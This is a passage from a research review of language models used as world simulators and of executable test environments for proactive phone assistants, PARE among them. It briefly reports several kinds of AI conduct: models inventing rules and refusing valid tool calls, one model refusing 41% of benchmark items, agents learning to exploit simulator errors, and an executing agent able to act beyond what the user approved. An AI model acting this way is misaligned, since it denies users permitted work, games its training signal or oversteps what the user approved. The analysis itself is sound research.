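In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) modified 31 text games, each built around an everyday or scientific idea such as mixing paint, to print their whole state, meaning every object with its properties and location. They followed a winning series of moves and tried every permitted action along the way, which produced the 76,369 state transitions in the ByteSized32-State-Prediction dataset. For a sample of 2,954 transitions, GPT-4 received the true state before an action, the action and usually the game's rules, and had to predict the next state.

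Some changes in the games result directly from the player's action, while others follow without any command. For example, when a player turns on a sink, the direct change is that the sink is on, and a cup in the sink then fills with water. GPT-4 predicted at most 77.1% of the direct changes and 49.7% of the changes that followed. When it had to predict both kinds together, it was right on at most 59.9% of transitions that changed the state. It tended to record the player's action but miss the consequences, including some it could predict when that was its only task.

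Phones also have changes that nobody commands, such as a reminder going off, an offer expiring, or a cancelled meeting disappearing from a colleague's calendar. A text-based gym can omit a reminder that was due, though it can't be wrong about which emails arrive, because it generates them. GPT-4 predicted changes of this kind better with written rules. Without them, its best score on these changes fell to 24.4%.

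The errors were concentrated in properties that required arithmetic or background knowledge, such as a temperature or a camera's aperture. Four of the authors tried the task and were right 80% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-4. But they used the five games on which GPT-4 had done worst and, where possible, chose transitions so that GPT-4 would be right on half of them. The comparison therefore shows that a careful person can usually do the task, but it is a poor measure of the typical gap between people and GPT-4.

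GPT-4 is now an old model, so this result is mainly of historical interest. In the condition that produced the 59.9%, GPT-4 also got only 63.5% of the states that should have stayed the same right. More recent models rarely make mistakes on these states.

### From one step to a whole episode

GPT-4 received the true state before every prediction, but a gym has to build on its own earlier output. Wang, Todd and colleagues estimated the effect over several steps with the same calculation as the earlier one for the gym's notes. If each step is correct with probability $p$, the probability that $n$ steps are all correct is

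$$p^n$$

At the paper's best accuracy of 59.9% per step, about 0.6% of ten-step episodes would be free of errors ($0.599^{10}$). At 95% per step, about 36% of twenty-step episodes would be free of errors, and at 99%, about 82% would be.

The formula requires errors to be independent and equally likely at every step. Real errors probably cluster, because a model that doesn't understand one app will keep getting that app wrong. Suppose a model never errs in half of the scenarios and is 80% accurate per step in the other half. Its average accuracy is 90%, so the formula predicts that 12% of twenty-step episodes will be error-free. The true figure is about 51%, nearly all of it from the easy half.

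*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, similarly calls the independent compounding formula "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law" and describes outcomes as either fine or catastrophically derailed. If simulators behave in the same way, many of a gym's scenarios may be sound and others useless. The gym's designer would want to remove the useless ones but would need a correct record of the state to identify them.

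However the errors cluster, the chance of at least one error in $n$ steps is at most $n$ times the average error rate, so a 1% error rate can affect at most 20% of twenty-step episodes. The survey *World Models* (2026) cites a similar bound on the gap between the rewards an agent would earn in a learned simulator and in the real environment. That bound grows in proportion to both the number of steps and the error per step.

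The error rate may rise during an episode, because a false statement becomes part of the model's input for the next step. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several partial remedies, including methods that regularly return to observed evidence. Such methods are difficult to use in a text-based gym, where most of the evidence is text the gym has generated.

The formula also treats any error as making an episode unusable, although many errors would not affect the test. If only one error in ten affects a fact that matters, a model with 95% accuracy per step would leave about 90% of twenty-step episodes usable, rather than 36%. The share may well be higher, though, because scenarios for proactive assistants are usually built around something that has just changed, and models make their errors on changes.

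### When the model has the state and the code

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, studied single steps so that errors could not accumulate. They began with 191 simulated environments, such as a fund-management system and a login service, all running as Python programs. An agent used the tools in these environments while the program recorded the state before and after each tool call. The researchers then chose 400 of these calls from 167 environments.

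For each call, the model being tested received the complete state, the call and the tool's code. It had to predict the message the tool would return and list every change to the stored data. The researchers scored the message and the resulting state separately, and each had to match the program's output exactly. Of the 400 calls, 100 changed nothing (20 because the call failed), 50 made one or two changes, 200 made three to six, and 50 made seven to twelve.

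The table shows the share of states that seven leading models predicted correctly. The last two columns cover all 300 calls that changed the state, first with the models answering directly and then with reasoning mode on.

| Model | No change | 1–2 changes | 3–6 changes | 7–12 changes | All changes, direct | All changes, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 22% | 8.5% | 4% | 10.0% | 19.0% |
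| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 46% | 17.0% | 24% | 23.0% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 40% | 17.5% | 26% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 48% | 17.5% | 18% | 22.7% | 24.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 40% | 12.0% | 16% | 17.3% | 19.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 50% | 16.0% | 22% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 44% | 14.0% | 28% | 21.3% | 22.0% |

The models almost always identified when the data should stay the same, but their scores fell steeply when something had to change, even though they had the full state and the exact rules.

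Messages were easier to predict than states. On calls with three to six changes, GLM-5 got 81.5% of the messages right but only 14% of the states. For four of the models, at least half of the wrong states on calls with three or more changes came with a fully correct message. Such a message gives an assistant no sign that the state is wrong. The same failure in a text-based gym would be an event that correctly reports Maria's new appointment time while the notes still contain the old one.

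Some errors came from rules the models invented. One call recorded three sightings of wildlife, and the program accepted them all. Three models rejected the sightings as having invalid latitudes, although one of the latitudes was 38.75, which is valid. DeepSeek-V3.2 also rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to complete a task as already complete, although the state in its prompt listed the task as in progress.

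### Why more changes are not always harder

In Liu and colleagues' table, six of the seven models did better on calls with seven to twelve state changes than on calls with three to six. The table therefore doesn't support their description of the fall in accuracy as a "state-change cliff", or their statement that most models approach zero on calls with seven to twelve changes.

The researchers explain why in the appendix. Of the calls with seven or more changes, 15 were predicted correctly by at least one model, and all 15 made many changes of the same kind. One call blocked a rental property from 1 to 10 May 2025, which added ten nearly identical calendar entries. Six models predicted it correctly because they only had to continue a list of dates. Other calls overwrote every field of one record with values already in the command. Five changes can be much harder to predict than ten similar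 ones if the model has to work out each of the five separately.

Some groups were also very small, with as few as four calls for a given number of changes. Liu and colleagues therefore built a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes from zero to twelve. Depending on the model, 53–81% of the states were right after one change, 22–39% after two and 1–6% after five. The scores rose to 6–24% at seven changes and then fell again. Accuracy declines unevenly as changes are added, so the number of changes is only a rough guide to difficulty.

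### Clock values and exact matching

A call that checks a one-time password shows how strict the scoring is. The program marks the password as used and updates four other fields, one of which stores the current time. Qwen3.5 identified all five fields, but the time it gave was off by about 34 seconds, so its whole prediction counted as wrong. No model could have known the right value, because the prompt did not include the time at which the program would run.

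Values of this sort appear in 23–28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes, so they can't explain most of the decline. GPT-5.4 got 48 of these 250 calls right, and about 57 of its 202 failures involved such a value. If the clock were the only source of error in all 57 and those errors weren't counted, GPT-5.4's score would rise from 19% to about 42%. The real rise would be smaller, because models often made other mistakes in the same calls. On the password call, for example, GPT-5.4 predicted no changes.

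A wrong clock value would also matter less in a text-based gym. No program runs alongside the gym, so whatever time the gym generates for the password's use is the correct one, and later text only has to be consistent with it. Exact matching tests whether a model can reproduce the behavior of one particular program, which is more than most gyms need.

Other errors would cause problems in any simulation. When a call created a new record as well as changing existing ones, models often left out the new record. Among failed predictions for calls with three or more changes, 68–79% of those that should have included a new record omitted it. One omission was the log entry that a program made when someone returned equipment. An assistant that later looked for the entry would not find it and might reasonably conclude that the equipment was still on loan.

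Reasoning before answering nearly doubled DeepSeek-V3.2's score on calls that changed something, to 19%, but no other model gained more than about 2.4 percentage points. Most models scored between 22% and 25%, which is oddly close for such different models. Perhaps some feature of the calls, beyond the clock values, makes an exact match very hard for all of them. The scores are therefore good evidence that models make many mistakes when several things change, but they probably overstate how often a gym's state would be wrong in a way that mattered.

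### Inferring the state from the history

The models in EnvSimBench did not have to remember earlier changes. A simulator that sees only an episode's history must work out the current state from it, and if it misses an earlier change, its predictions about anything that depends on that change may also be wrong. Researchers call this gradual loss of accuracy state drift. Lu and colleagues' gym falls between these two cases because it uses written notes.

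*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction from history on more recent models. Each of its 1,632 items gives a model a series of actions and responses, then a final action whose response the model must predict. The correct answers come from running the final action in a real program or in a simulator with fixed rules. The items cover code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and customer-service dialogue.

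GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored highest, at 49.6%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 28.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 came third with 26.4%, but it refused 41% of the items, and each refusal counted as a failure. Nearly all the refusals came from Anthropic's safeguards against cyber misuse. Every model failed on 631 of the items.

Some answers clearly showed drift. In one game, the player had used up a crafting quota that the game had set eleven turns earlier. Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the next attempt would succeed, which would have seemed plausible from the last action alone. Another item required the model to track a number that changed 49 times over 720 turns and that the program never displayed. GPT-6 Astra gave the correct value, 89. Grok 4.6 calculated 262, then applied every later rule correctly to that wrong number.

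The paper's abstract reports that success falls to 5.1% when an action must also change dependent objects. The appendix shows that this figure does not directly measure the problem with Maria's reminder and taxi booking. Of the 977 items behind it, 945 are long audits like the one with 720 turns, which the researchers put in this category because of how they built them. The researchers compared the states before and after the action in only 24 items to check that it had changed something it did not name. The models passed 51.9% of those, compared with 43.5% of the items in which nothing changed. The low figure therefore reflects the difficulty of long audits, which require long answers and count the whole answer as a failure if one value is wrong.

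The twenty models passed 42.3% of the items on average when the information that decided the answer was at most 40 turns back, but only 11.4% when it was further back. Distance alone may not explain this gap, because the distant items were mostly audits. The gap disappeared among items that the researchers had generated by the same method, although this comparison covers few distances above 300 turns.

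An episode with a proactive assistant is more like the shorter items, of which GPT-6 Astra passed 73.5%. That number is not suitable for the compounding formula, because each item targets a particular difficulty and the researchers discarded any that a model could solve without the relevant history, whereas many steps in an ordinary episode are easy. Saban and colleagues also point out that every item starts from a correct history, so they did not measure how errors build up. Their result does show that the best model they tested often makes mistakes when a simulation becomes difficult, even over a short history.

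### Models trained to simulate

All but two of the models in GlobeBench are general-purpose, and a model trained specifically to predict state changes might do better. Liu and colleagues trained one with 4 billion parameters on 6,230 recorded tool calls from environments that were not in their test. It predicted 45.3% of the 400 states correctly, compared with 42.3% for the best of the much larger models when answering directly and 43.5% with reasoning. Its advantage was on calls with one to four changes. It was right 80% of the time after one change but only 2% after five, and on calls with seven to twelve changes it did worse than six of the seven large models.

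A version trained only on calls that changed something got even more states right, 47.5%. But it gave the wrong message for every call that failed or changed nothing, so an assistant working with that simulator would never receive a correct error message.

In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the text games from 2024. They first trained it on worked answers, then rewarded it according to how well its predicted states matched the game's. Its accuracy rose from 7.1% to 63.2%, close to the 64.8% they list for GPT-4. The small model got 83.7% of unchanged states and 33.8% of changed ones right, while GPT-4 got 73.9% and 51.6%, so the small model caught up mostly by learning to leave states unchanged. These GPT-4 figures come from a condition in which it listed only the differences. When it wrote out the whole state, it got 59.9% of changed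 states right, which makes the gap on those states larger.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a simulator trained on more than ten million recorded interactions with seven kinds of environment, including Android phones, websites and command lines. It beat leading general-purpose models on the team's own benchmark, where a judge model rates each prediction on five qualities by comparing it with the true response. On GlobeBench, the smaller of the simulator's two versions passed only 14.5% of the items and finished fifteenth out of twenty. The scoring may explain part of the difference, since a realistic and mostly accurate response can earn a good rating from the judge even if it contains one wrong value, which would fail it on GlobeBench. GlobeBench's stricter standard is the relevant one for keeping track of an appointment.

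### Imperfect feedback can still train an agent

Simulators with these weaknesses have still been useful for training. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) presents Simia, in which a language model generates tool responses without access to the real environment. The model is given the history, the tool descriptions, an example of a completed task and the response format. The simulated responses provide both worked examples for agents to imitate and an environment for them to practise in. The Qwen team reported that agents trained in its simulator improved more than agents trained only in real environments. One reason is that the simulator can be controlled. For example, it can be instructed to return incomplete search results so that the agent has to learn to search again.

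*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) explains why an agent can learn from false feedback. An agent that asks a simulated weather service about Seattle needs to learn to choose the right tool, give it the right city and date, and read the answer correctly. It can learn this from a forecast unrelated to the actual weather, as long as the feedback is reasonable and consistent.

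The argument works well for a weather forecast, which the agent only reads. But an agent changes a calendar and may read it again later, so the simulator has to keep track of the change to give consistent feedback. Simulator errors can also lead to bad habits, because, as Saban and colleagues warn, training will reward an agent for exploiting any error it can. For instance, an assistant trained on a simulator that always reports success would learn that it never needs to check its work.

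Errors in the simulated state matter more in testing than in training. Training can still work with some wrong feedback if most of it is right, and the trainer can measure the result afterwards in a real environment. A test has no later check, so if the simulated state is wrong when the researcher scores the assistant, the score is wrong too.

### Letting a model write the simulator

Language models can also build a simulator without predicting every state. A model writes the program for an app once, and the program then carries out the actions and stores the data, so only code updates the state. This keeps much of the low cost of a text simulation, since nobody has to write each app by hand. The environments in EnvSimBench came from EnvScaler, a project that generates them automatically in this way. When Liu and colleagues replaced several large models in EnvScaler's production process with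 their small trained model, 204 environments passed the quality filter instead of 191, at less than a tenth of the cost. They concede that the evaluation was partly circular, because the filter resembled the model's training data.

Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, did this on a large scale. They collected more than 30,000 tool descriptions and sorted them into over 1,000 domains. For each domain they generated a database and Python code that lets the tools read from and write to it. They then had agents work for simulated users and kept an example for training only if the database ended up in the intended state. An example could include a failed call if the agent recovered from it.

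Generated code may still behave differently from the app it imitates. To address this, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, recorded how real apps, including Slack, Instagram and the workplace platform Lark, responded to valid requests and to invalid ones devised by a language model. A model then reproduced this behaviour in a Python program for each tool. For example, the program for adding a calendar event first checks that the calendar exists.

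The researchers tested the programs on 50 recorded requests to Lark, half of which had failed, recreating the state Lark was in before each one. The programs matched Lark on whether the request succeeded or failed in 94% of cases. A simulator based only on the tools' documentation matched in 58%, barely better than guessing. This is a small sample from one platform, and it is better evidence for recording real behaviour than for using code. The test also didn't check whether the stored data were right after each successful request.

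Even so, the remaining 6% differs from a 6% error rate in a language model that predicts each step, because mistakes in code recur under the same conditions and do not build up merely because an episode is long. A mistake in code may still affect every scenario that uses the tool, which can bias a test until a researcher corrects it.

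## What must an executable environment contain?

An environment for testing a proactive assistant needs apps that store data, such as a calendar that holds Maria's dentist appointment at 16:00. It also needs a user who uses the calendar, receives messages and answers the assistant's offers. Researchers had built simulated apps with stored data well before PARE, but the simulated people in them mostly gave instructions and waited.

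### PARE's starting point

PARE extends Agents Research Environments (ARE), a platform from Meta that Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues (2025) describe in *ARE*. An app in ARE is a set of tools that work on the same data. The email app, for example, has separate tools for sending and deleting messages, and both change the same mailbox. Anything that happens in the simulation is an event, and the assistant receives notifications about some events.

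The apps are stateful. According to *Apps*, a page of Meta's documentation for the platform, the same call can return different results at different times because the result depends on the app's data. Each app can also export its whole state as a snapshot, which researchers can compare with another snapshot or use to reset the app.

ARE's simulated clock keeps running while the assistant works, so an email can arrive during a search. By default, the time a model takes to generate its response also passes on this clock. Under this rule, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort completed none of the scenarios with time limits, compared with 34.4% when every action took exactly one second. If the assistant chooses to wait, the simulation jumps to the next event, so a scenario lasting hours can finish in minutes.

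ARE comes with a simulated phone called Mobile, whose user sends a request and then waits for the assistant to report back. Nathani and colleagues object that this user cannot use the apps. That fairly describes Mobile's scenarios, although ARE already let developers reserve a tool for the user, the assistant or outside events. Mobile also pauses between turns until the user sends another message, so a proactive assistant would have no activity to observe.

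Much of this already existed in three other environments. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), which comes from a group at Apple and not the one behind ProactiveAgent, has tools that depend on stored settings. Sending a message fails if mobile service is off, and mobile service cannot be turned on in low-battery mode. The assistant has to work this out from the errors. The simulated user can talk to the assistant, but its only tool ends the conversation.

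AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024) has much more data. *ProST* (2025), a later paper on training small models, lists its contents as nine apps, 457 functions and 101 database tables with 370,000 rows, representing around 100 people. The assistant receives a written instruction and carries it out by writing code. The people exist only as data, and nobody else uses the apps while the assistant works.

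*τ²-Bench*, by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), lets the simulated user act. In its telecom tasks, a customer-service assistant has 13 tools for the phone company's records, and the customer has 30 tools for a simulated phone. If the assistant enables roaming in the records, the customer's phone can roam. But the customer uses the phone only when the assistant asks, and customers in the retail and airline tasks have no tools.

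| Environment | What persists | What the simulated user can do |
|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | Phone settings, contacts, messages and reminders | Talk to the assistant and end the conversation |
| AppWorld | The data of nine apps | Nothing beyond the written instruction |
| τ²-bench, telecom tasks | Company records and the customer's phone | Talk, and operate the phone when asked |
| ARE's Mobile | App data | Send requests and replies |
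| PARE | App data and the user's place in each app | Use the apps unprompted and answer offers |

PARE's main addition is a simulated user who pursues a goal in the apps without talking to the assistant first. Some earlier environments already kept persistent state or gave a simulated user tools.

### Shared data and two ways to reach it

The user in PARE has nine apps with screens: email, messaging, calendar, contacts, reminders, notes, shopping, cabs and apartment listings. Most add screens to ARE's existing data and functions. The user and the assistant can in principle perform the same operations on the data, but they reach them differently.

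For the user, each app is modeled as a finite state machine, which is a set of screens, each with its permitted actions and the screens they lead to. The contacts app, for example, has a list, a page for each contact and an editing form. From the list, the user can search, open a contact or create a new one. To correct a phone number, she must open the contact and then the form.

PARE also tracks which app is in the foreground and which are open in the background. If the user leaves a half-finished search to check a message, she can return to the same screen. In the formal model of Nathani and colleagues, the current screen and app determine what the user can do next:

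$$\mathcal{A}_U(x, y) \subseteq \mathcal{A}_U^{all}$$

Here $x$ is the screen, $y$ is the app in the foreground, and $\mathcal{A}_U^{all}$ is the set of all actions the user could take on the phone.

The assistant calls functions directly instead of navigating screens, so it can search the calendar while the user is reading an email. Nathani and colleagues argue that this matches real phones, where people can use only what is on the screen but an assistant can reach any function through the software behind the apps. This is plausible for an assistant made by the phone's manufacturer, but another company's assistant might lack that access and have to use the screen.

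### Notifications, scheduled events and turns

PARE sends the user's actions to the assistant as observations, and it sends the assistant's messages to the user. It also notifies both of outside events, such as a new email, but the user receives a shortened notification.

Nathani and colleagues describe email notifications inconsistently. Their main text says that a notification shows the sender, the subject and the beginning of the message, but an appendix mentions only the sender and subject. The difference affects how early the assistant's offer can make sense to the user, since the first line may already reveal that the sender wants a meeting.

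Researchers can also choose which events the environment announces to the assistant, and ARE has three settings for this. At the lowest, it announces only the user's messages. The middle setting adds events such as new emails and cancelled rides, and the highest includes everything, even new products in the shop. The assistant can still look for changes it wasn't told about, so a lower setting tests whether it does.

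Scheduled events represent the world outside the phone, but they may not fit what the user has done. In the earlier example, the dental practice thanked Maria for agreeing to 16:00 even though she had turned the new time down. ARE partly solves this by letting an event depend on earlier events or wait until a condition is met in the simulation. The scenario's author could make the thank-you message wait until the calendar shows the appointment at 16:00. This works only for reactions that the author anticipates, whereas a language model writing events as it goes could respond to anything Maria did.

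Stored data can also be inconsistent from the start. A language model wrote most of the personal content in Mobile's apps, guided by a procedure that, for example, ensured that people mentioned in emails were in the contacts. Andrews and colleagues say the procedure does not check whether message times fit the calendar, or whether a photo mentioned in a message exists as a file. If the photo is missing, the program will always report that it doesn't exist, and an assistant that promised to send it will look careless.

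The user and the assistant take turns, and the user goes first. In the main experiments, an episode lasts at most ten turns. The user takes one action per turn, while the assistant can take up to five steps when observing and up to ten when carrying out an accepted proposal.

This turn-taking makes episodes easier to analyse, but it removes some difficulties of real use. The user and the assistant can never edit the same appointment at once, and even a slow assistant always gets its turn before the user moves on. Andrews and colleagues criticise earlier tests for pausing the environment while the assistant works, and PARE partly brings this pause back, at least for the user.

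### Observing and executing

PARE includes an assistant with two parts. The first part observes the user's activity through read access to all apps, and it ends each turn by either waiting or sending the user a proposal. If the user accepts, the second part carries out the proposal and can use every function of the scenario's apps. It does not report progress until it has finished the task or found it impossible, and then the first part resumes observing.

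The program enforces permission only until the user accepts a proposal. The observing part has no tools for changing data, so it cannot delete an apartment from the saved list even if it misjudges the user. The executing part has tools to do much more than the user approved, and only its written instructions require it to follow the approved task exactly. If she agrees to remove three apartments, it could also send an email in her name.

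Nathani and colleagues also intend the split to protect privacy. A small model on the phone would observe constantly, and a larger one would take over after the user accepts, so private data would stay on the phone until then. They did not test this combination and used the same model for both jobs in their experiments.

These two modes are part of the assistant's design, and an executable environment could work without them. Some useful help doesn't need permission. In the paper's opening example, the assistant adds soap to the shopping list without asking, which PARE's own assistant cannot do. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of initiative: preparing material without showing it, suggesting something for review, and acting without confirmation. If an assistant always asks, a test can't show whether it recognizes when asking is unnecessary.

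### The formal model

Nathani and colleagues write the four parts of PARE's state as

$$\mathcal{S} = \mathcal{S}_{app} \times \mathcal{S}_{global} \times \mathcal{S}_{db} \times \mathcal{S}_{history}$$

The parts stand for the screen, the foreground app, the stored data and the recent history. For example, Maria may be on the mailbox screen of the email app, with a 16:00 dentist appointment in the stored data and a notification from Tom in her recent history.

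PARE's whole model is called a Stackelberg POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). A decision process has states, actions that change them, and rewards. It is Markov if the current state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next, and partially observable if whoever is acting can see only some of the state. In PARE, the assistant doesn't know the user's goal and has to infer it. The user doesn't see the assistant's actions, and sees stored data only when she opens a screen that shows it.

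"Stackelberg" refers to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first and others respond. The paper uses only this order of moves from his theory. The user leads and the assistant follows, so the assistant's observation includes the action the user has just taken. In the economic models, the leader usually chooses its move with the follower's best response in mind, whereas PARE's user is just trying to get something done on the phone.

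The model as printed leaves out two things the software needs. The first is the clock, together with the queue of scheduled events. Suppose Maria is on the same screen with the same data twice, but an email is due in one minute the first time and in one hour the second. The same action can then lead to different next states, although in the model the current state and the action fully determine the next state. ARE's own definition of state avoids this problem by including the part of the program that manages time.

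The formal model also omits the assistant's mode. In the model, the assistant can only read, propose and wait, regardless of the state. This fits the observing mode, but after the user accepts a proposal, the assistant can also change data. Neither omission suggests a fault in the software, but anyone building a similar environment from the formal description would have to add both missing parts.

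### Sending an email

Tom has asked Maria for a call at 16:00 on Thursday, when she will be at the dentist. She has forgotten that the appointment moved and is about to agree. An assistant could reply to Tom with a single tool call containing the recipient and the text, but Maria has to go through the email app's screens.

| Maria's action | Screen afterwards | Stored emails | What the assistant can infer |
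|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the email app | Mailbox | Unchanged | She wants to read or write something |
| Starts a draft | Draft | Unchanged | She is going to write to someone |
| Sets Tom as the recipient | Draft | Unchanged | She is probably answering his question about the call |
| Enters "Yes, 16:00 works" | Draft | Unchanged | She has overlooked the dentist appointment |
| Sends the email | Mailbox | New email in the sent folder | Tom now expects a call |

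The intermediate steps give the assistant time to help. Once Maria has chosen Tom as the recipient, the assistant can read his message, check the calendar for Thursday and offer to suggest another time. If she could send the email with one command, the assistant would learn her plan only after the email was sent. It could then offer to write a correction, which is less useful.

The steps also show what the user already knows. When Maria opens an email, the assistant can tell that she has the full text in front of her. If she discards a draft, she may have changed her mind, and an offer to finish it would probably be unwelcome.

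Some of this information would be available without screens. In Nathani and colleagues' comparison of the two designs, a user with direct access sends a text message by searching for the conversation and then sending, while PARE's user opens the messaging app, searches, opens the conversation and sends. An assistant might learn from the search alone who the message is for. Nathani and colleagues did not run their scenarios with a direct-access user, so they did not measure how much the extra steps help the assistant.

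The steps are also tidier than real behaviour. The simulated user fills each field with one action, so the assistant never sees a half-written sentence or a long pause over a difficult reply. The simulated user is also instructed to act "naturally and efficiently", but people are often inefficient. Someone might open a draft only to copy an address, then forget about the draft.

Navigation also uses up turns. Maria has ten turns with one action each, and this email takes five of them, even without a subject line. A simulated user who also had to check the calendar and answer a proposal might run out of turns before finishing. The limit makes the assistant's help more valuable than it would be to someone who could take another minute.

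### Which parts keep track of the state?

To keep track of state, an executable environment needs a data store, code that changes it, and a way for everyone to read the result. ARE had all of these before PARE existed. Without PARE's screens, shortened notifications and two-part assistant, the calendar would still show the dentist appointment at 16:00.

Two later projects describe this core well. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026) simulates a phone with three layers: a list of tools, the code behind them, and a shared database. For each tool call, the code checks the details, updates the data, logs the operation, and returns a result or an error. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with long-term memory, adds the rule that every action that changes the state must have an effect someone can observe, either by reading the data later or in an export of the final state. Otherwise,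 an environment might store a change that no participant or researcher could detect.

The main purpose of the screens is to make the simulated user behave more like a person with a phone. They also prevent some impossible actions, such as editing an event that the user hasn't opened, but ordinary functions can reject impossible commands too, as they do in ToolSandbox when mobile service is off. Screens are necessary for tracking state only if the test depends on what the user has looked at. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether an offer came before or after Maria read Tom's email needs a record of what she opened.

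A test of proactive help needs someone to answer the assistant's offers, a user who acts without first making a request, and an assistant that can observe some of this activity. Without such a user, the environment tests only reactive assistants, even if its data is perfect.

How much the assistant should observe is a separate choice. In *Cowork-Gym* (2026), a simulated user corrects misunderstandings and changes files in a shared workspace. The assistant sees the user's messages and the changed files but not the steps in between. This would suit an assistant that works on shared documents, but it would remove the most useful evidence for one that is supposed to notice Maria's mistake before she sends the email.

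There is some evidence that restricting the simulated user makes it more reliable. Barres and colleagues found errors in 16% of conversations with their telecom customer, whose actions depend on tools and the state of the phone, and in 40% of conversations with their retail customer, who has no tools. The tasks also differed, so the tools may not explain the whole gap. The result supports giving a simulated user a limited set of actions tied to stored data, but it doesn't show that those actions have to be arranged in screens.

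Shortened notifications don't affect the accuracy of the data, but they could change which assistant scores best. If the user received the full text of every email immediately, acting hastily would lower an assistant's score less.

PARE also leaves out changes in the user's trust, and Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users do not differ in trust or personality. After two bad offers, a real user may be less willing to consider the third, however good it is. Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym, a simulated environment with ten scenarios, each covering seven to ten days, and three versions of the user for each scenario. The users differ in how much initiative they want from the assistant, and their trust depends on how earlier interactions went. This trust is part of the state, like the calendar, because it persists and affects what happens next. It is harder to store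 because nobody can look up the correct value.

### Tool calls instead of screen images

In PARE, the user receives a text description of where it is and what it can do, and chooses a command such as "open contact". Neither the user nor the assistant sees screenshots. Nathani and colleagues say that PARE therefore cannot test whether an assistant understands what is on a screen.

An assistant that works through images can fail in ways that PARE cannot detect. It may tap the wrong one of two similar buttons, miss an item further down the page, or type into the wrong field. It may also need information that appears only in a picture, such as the date on a photographed concert poster.

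Nathani and colleagues present tool calls as a privacy advantage, because the assistant learns which actions the user takes but does not see everything on the screen. This argument is weak for PARE's own assistant, because a screen image could well reveal less than the assistant can already access. It receives the full text of emails and can read the data in every app, including things the user hasn't opened for months.

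*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on an Android emulator, a program that runs a real phone operating system on a computer. The emulator has 23 apps, including replicas of Chinese shopping and food-delivery services. The assistant receives screenshots and responds by tapping at coordinates, dragging, scrolling or typing. Each task starts from the same saved copy of the phone, and a program checks results such as whether an alarm or order exists. KnowU-Bench is therefore an executable environment too, and its stored data are as persistent as PARE's.

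Of its 192 tasks, 64 are proactive. In these, the assistant receives the time, the location, the state of the phone and a log of the user's past actions. It can act directly, ask first, or stay silent. For example, it may have to decide whether to order coffee when the user arrives at the office in the morning. The same situation comes up with four users (a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother), and the right decision depends on each user's routine.

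KnowU-Bench's simulated user is much less active than PARE's. It answers questions and accepts or rejects proposals, but it doesn't operate the phone. The only user behaviour the assistant can learn from is in the log, which is complete before the task begins. KnowU-Bench could test whether an assistant can find Tom's message on a real screen, but its simulated user wouldn't open a draft and begin to agree to the wrong time, as Maria does.

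In PARE, the user can reject an offer, and an accepted offer leads to changes in the apps. Chen and colleagues are therefore wrong to include PARE among the earlier assessments of proactive help that they claim stop at predicting intentions or ranking suggestions. They are correct that PARE works through functions rather than a graphical interface.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest how much PARE misses by leaving out images. They examined every failure of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the eleven models they tested in April 2026. On proactive tasks, 60% of its failures were unwanted interventions, 20% missed opportunities, 15% problems navigating the screen, and 5% attempts to continue after a rejection. They conclude that the main difficulty is deciding when to help.

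The published scores imply that these percentages describe only 20 failures, three of them in navigation. An assistant that wrongly stays silent, or acts when it shouldn't, fails before its navigation matters, so the 15% is weak evidence of how often it would struggle to navigate on tasks where it made the right decision. The 42 tasks with explicit instructions are a better guide. Claude, the best model, failed eight of them, seven from the harder group of 24, so using the phone still caused failures even when the model knew what to do.

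A single score can overstate a weaker model's ability. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, completed 12.5% of the harder tasks with explicit instructions but 65.6% of the harder proactive ones, more than Claude's 53.1%. Its high proactive score probably reflects inaction rather than skill with the phone, since staying silent is the right answer in some proactive tasks and a model that rarely acts will get those right.

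Researchers can combine stored data, changing events and visible screens in one environment. *SentinelBench* (2026), which tests assistants on long monitoring tasks, has replicas of ten web apps, each with working screens and a database. Opening an email marks it as read, and deleting one moves it to the trash. A timeline adds new events. In *MobilePA-Bench*, the main assistant plans with tool calls and can also hand work to a second agent that operates the screen. To observe Maria as a real phone assistant might, an environment would need screens like these and a simulated user who navigates them.

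## How is help scored when actions change stored data?

In an executable environment, a researcher can open Maria's calendar after an episode and check whether the dentist appointment is at 16:00. The researcher must still decide in advance what the calendar should contain and whether a correct calendar is enough to call the assistant helpful. Nathani and colleagues score an assistant in PARE mainly on how many of the assistant's offers the user accepts, how many of her goals the user reaches, and how often the assistant makes an offer.

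### Three rates for one episode

The acceptance rate is the share of the assistant's proposals that the user accepts:

$$R_{Accept} = \frac{1}{|P_A|} \sum_{p_i \in P_A} \mathrm{ACCEPT}(p_i, G_U)$$

Here $P_A$ is the set of proposals and $G_U$ is the set of the user's goals. ACCEPT is 1 if the user believes that the proposal will help with at least one goal, and otherwise 0. The goal success rate is the share of goals that the user and the assistant have fulfilled between them by the end:

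$$R_{Succeed} = \frac{1}{|G_U|} \sum_{g_i \in G_U} \mathrm{SUCCEED}(g_i,\; A_U \cup A_A,\; S_{final})$$

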